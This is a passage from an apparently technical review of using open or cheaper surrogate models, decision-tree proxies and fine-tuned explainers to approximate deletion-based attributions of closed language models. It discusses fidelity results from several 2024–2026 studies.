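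The surrogate also did badly on the closed models' mistakes. On high-support questions that a hosted model got wrong and Qwen got right, the two had the same top sentence 40% to 49% of the time. When both gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence 66% to 80% of the time. An auditor who wants to know why a closed model made an error should first check whether the open model makes the same error.

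For short passages, a user could measure the closed model directly. The BoolQ prompts had 8.4 segments on average, so a complete set of deletions takes nine or ten queries. A surrogate helps more with long documents, methods that need thousands of queries, and interfaces that don't provide log-probabilities. It is also the only option for anything that needs the weights, such as computing a gradient. However, the study did not compare gradients. Two models could respond similarly to a deleted sentence and still have different gradients, and gradients often differ between image networks.

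### Cheaper models as stand-ins

Other researchers use small models as stand-ins mainly to save money. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates a large model's deletion attributions with those of a smaller one and reports that smaller stand-ins are less faithful to the large model.

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) explained GPT-4o and other expensive models by running LIME and a sampling version of SHAP on cheap ones. They estimated that 50 explanations of GPT-4o, at 1,000 queries each, would cost more than $100. Before using a cheap model, they tested its explanations against the expensive model's own on up to 50 examples, and they used it only on inputs where the two models gave the same answer. Explanations from the cheap models reached over 90% of the fidelity of those from the expensive ones.

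That figure isn't comparable with an attribution fidelity of 0.451, because Liu and colleagues score an explanation by how accurately its simple formula predicts the expensive model's answers on altered inputs. Two formulas can predict nearly the same answers while giving words different weights, as in the constructed example with correlated features.

Their practical test is easier to interpret. They removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, least important first, for as long as its performance stayed above 90% of the original. On average over eight tasks, they could remove 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55.4% using the cheap models' explanations, and 45.9% by deleting at random. The cheap models' explanations thus allowed 92% as many removals as GPT-4o's own, but gave only about 65% of the improvement over random deletion. This makes them useful for shortening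 prompts but a mediocre guide to what GPT-4o relies on.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) looks for the text that led a language model to take an action, such as calling a tool. Across five configurations, stand-in models that reproduced the acting model's actions more closely didn't consistently give better attributions. Two small Granite models that had low agreement with the acting model ranked the right sources higher than it did. But annotators had marked which sources were right, and a stand-in can find the passage that should have mattered even if the acting model used another one. The result therefore doesn't show that agreement is unimportant for explaining what the model actually used.

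### Training a proxy on the deletions

None of these stand-ins learned from the model it was meant to explain. In the image experiments, surrogates matched the teacher more closely when they were trained on its explanations as well as its outputs, so the same might work for text. Liu and colleagues suggest light fine-tuning to align a cheap model with the expensive one, but leave it to future work.

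*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a proxy on the target's responses to deletions, but the proxy is a set of boosted decision trees rather than a language model. For each prompt, it hides many random combinations of words or sentences, records the target's output each time, and fits the trees to the results. Combinations matter because deleting one segment at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two sentences were enough to support the answer, deleting one would change little and both would seem unimportant, while deleting both would change the answer.

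On combinations of hidden segments that it hadn't seen, the proxy predicted the target's output about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear model, which can't represent interactions between segments. It also needed about a tenth of the queries of an earlier method for finding these interactions. Training clearly helps here, but the trees are valid for only one prompt. For a prompt with 100 segments, the largest number of queries that Butler and colleagues tested is about 5,300, and the next prompt requires as many again. The trees also lack a useful gradient, which is what an analyst wanted from an open language model.

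For closed models that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) proposes a surrogate that learns how prompts and responses relate. A second network uses the surrogate to attribute a response to sentences in the prompt. Chlenski and colleagues also cite *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) as work on approximating attributions, but that paper uses small models to predict how well larger ones will do on reasoning tests. Predicting a test score accurately doesn't show which parts of a question the larger model relies on.

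Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a trained language model, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: B" at the end, and recorded how its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then fine-tuned models to predict these outcomes. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the answer would change and what it would be without the hint.

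| Model making the prediction | Exactly correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 8.9% |

The middle row applies to an outsider, who has to explain a closed model with a different one. The fine-tuned Llama model did far better than the untrained Qwen model, which predicted a change only 8.6% of the time although about half of the answers changed. But the Llama model was still 25 points behind the fine-tuned Qwen model. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to a model's privileged access to its own internals. In a related task, they found that explainers did better when their internal representations were more like the target's.

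These results suggest that training on deletions partly closes the gap, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the table has no score for an untrained Llama model. The task also involved only one kind of deletion, a hint in a fixed place, which is simpler than ranking every sentence in a passage. The fine-tuned models learned to state the outcome of a deletion in words, but the experiment didn't test whether Llama's own answers had come to depend on the hint as Qwen's did. An analyst would need to establish that before using Llama's gradient to explain Qwen.
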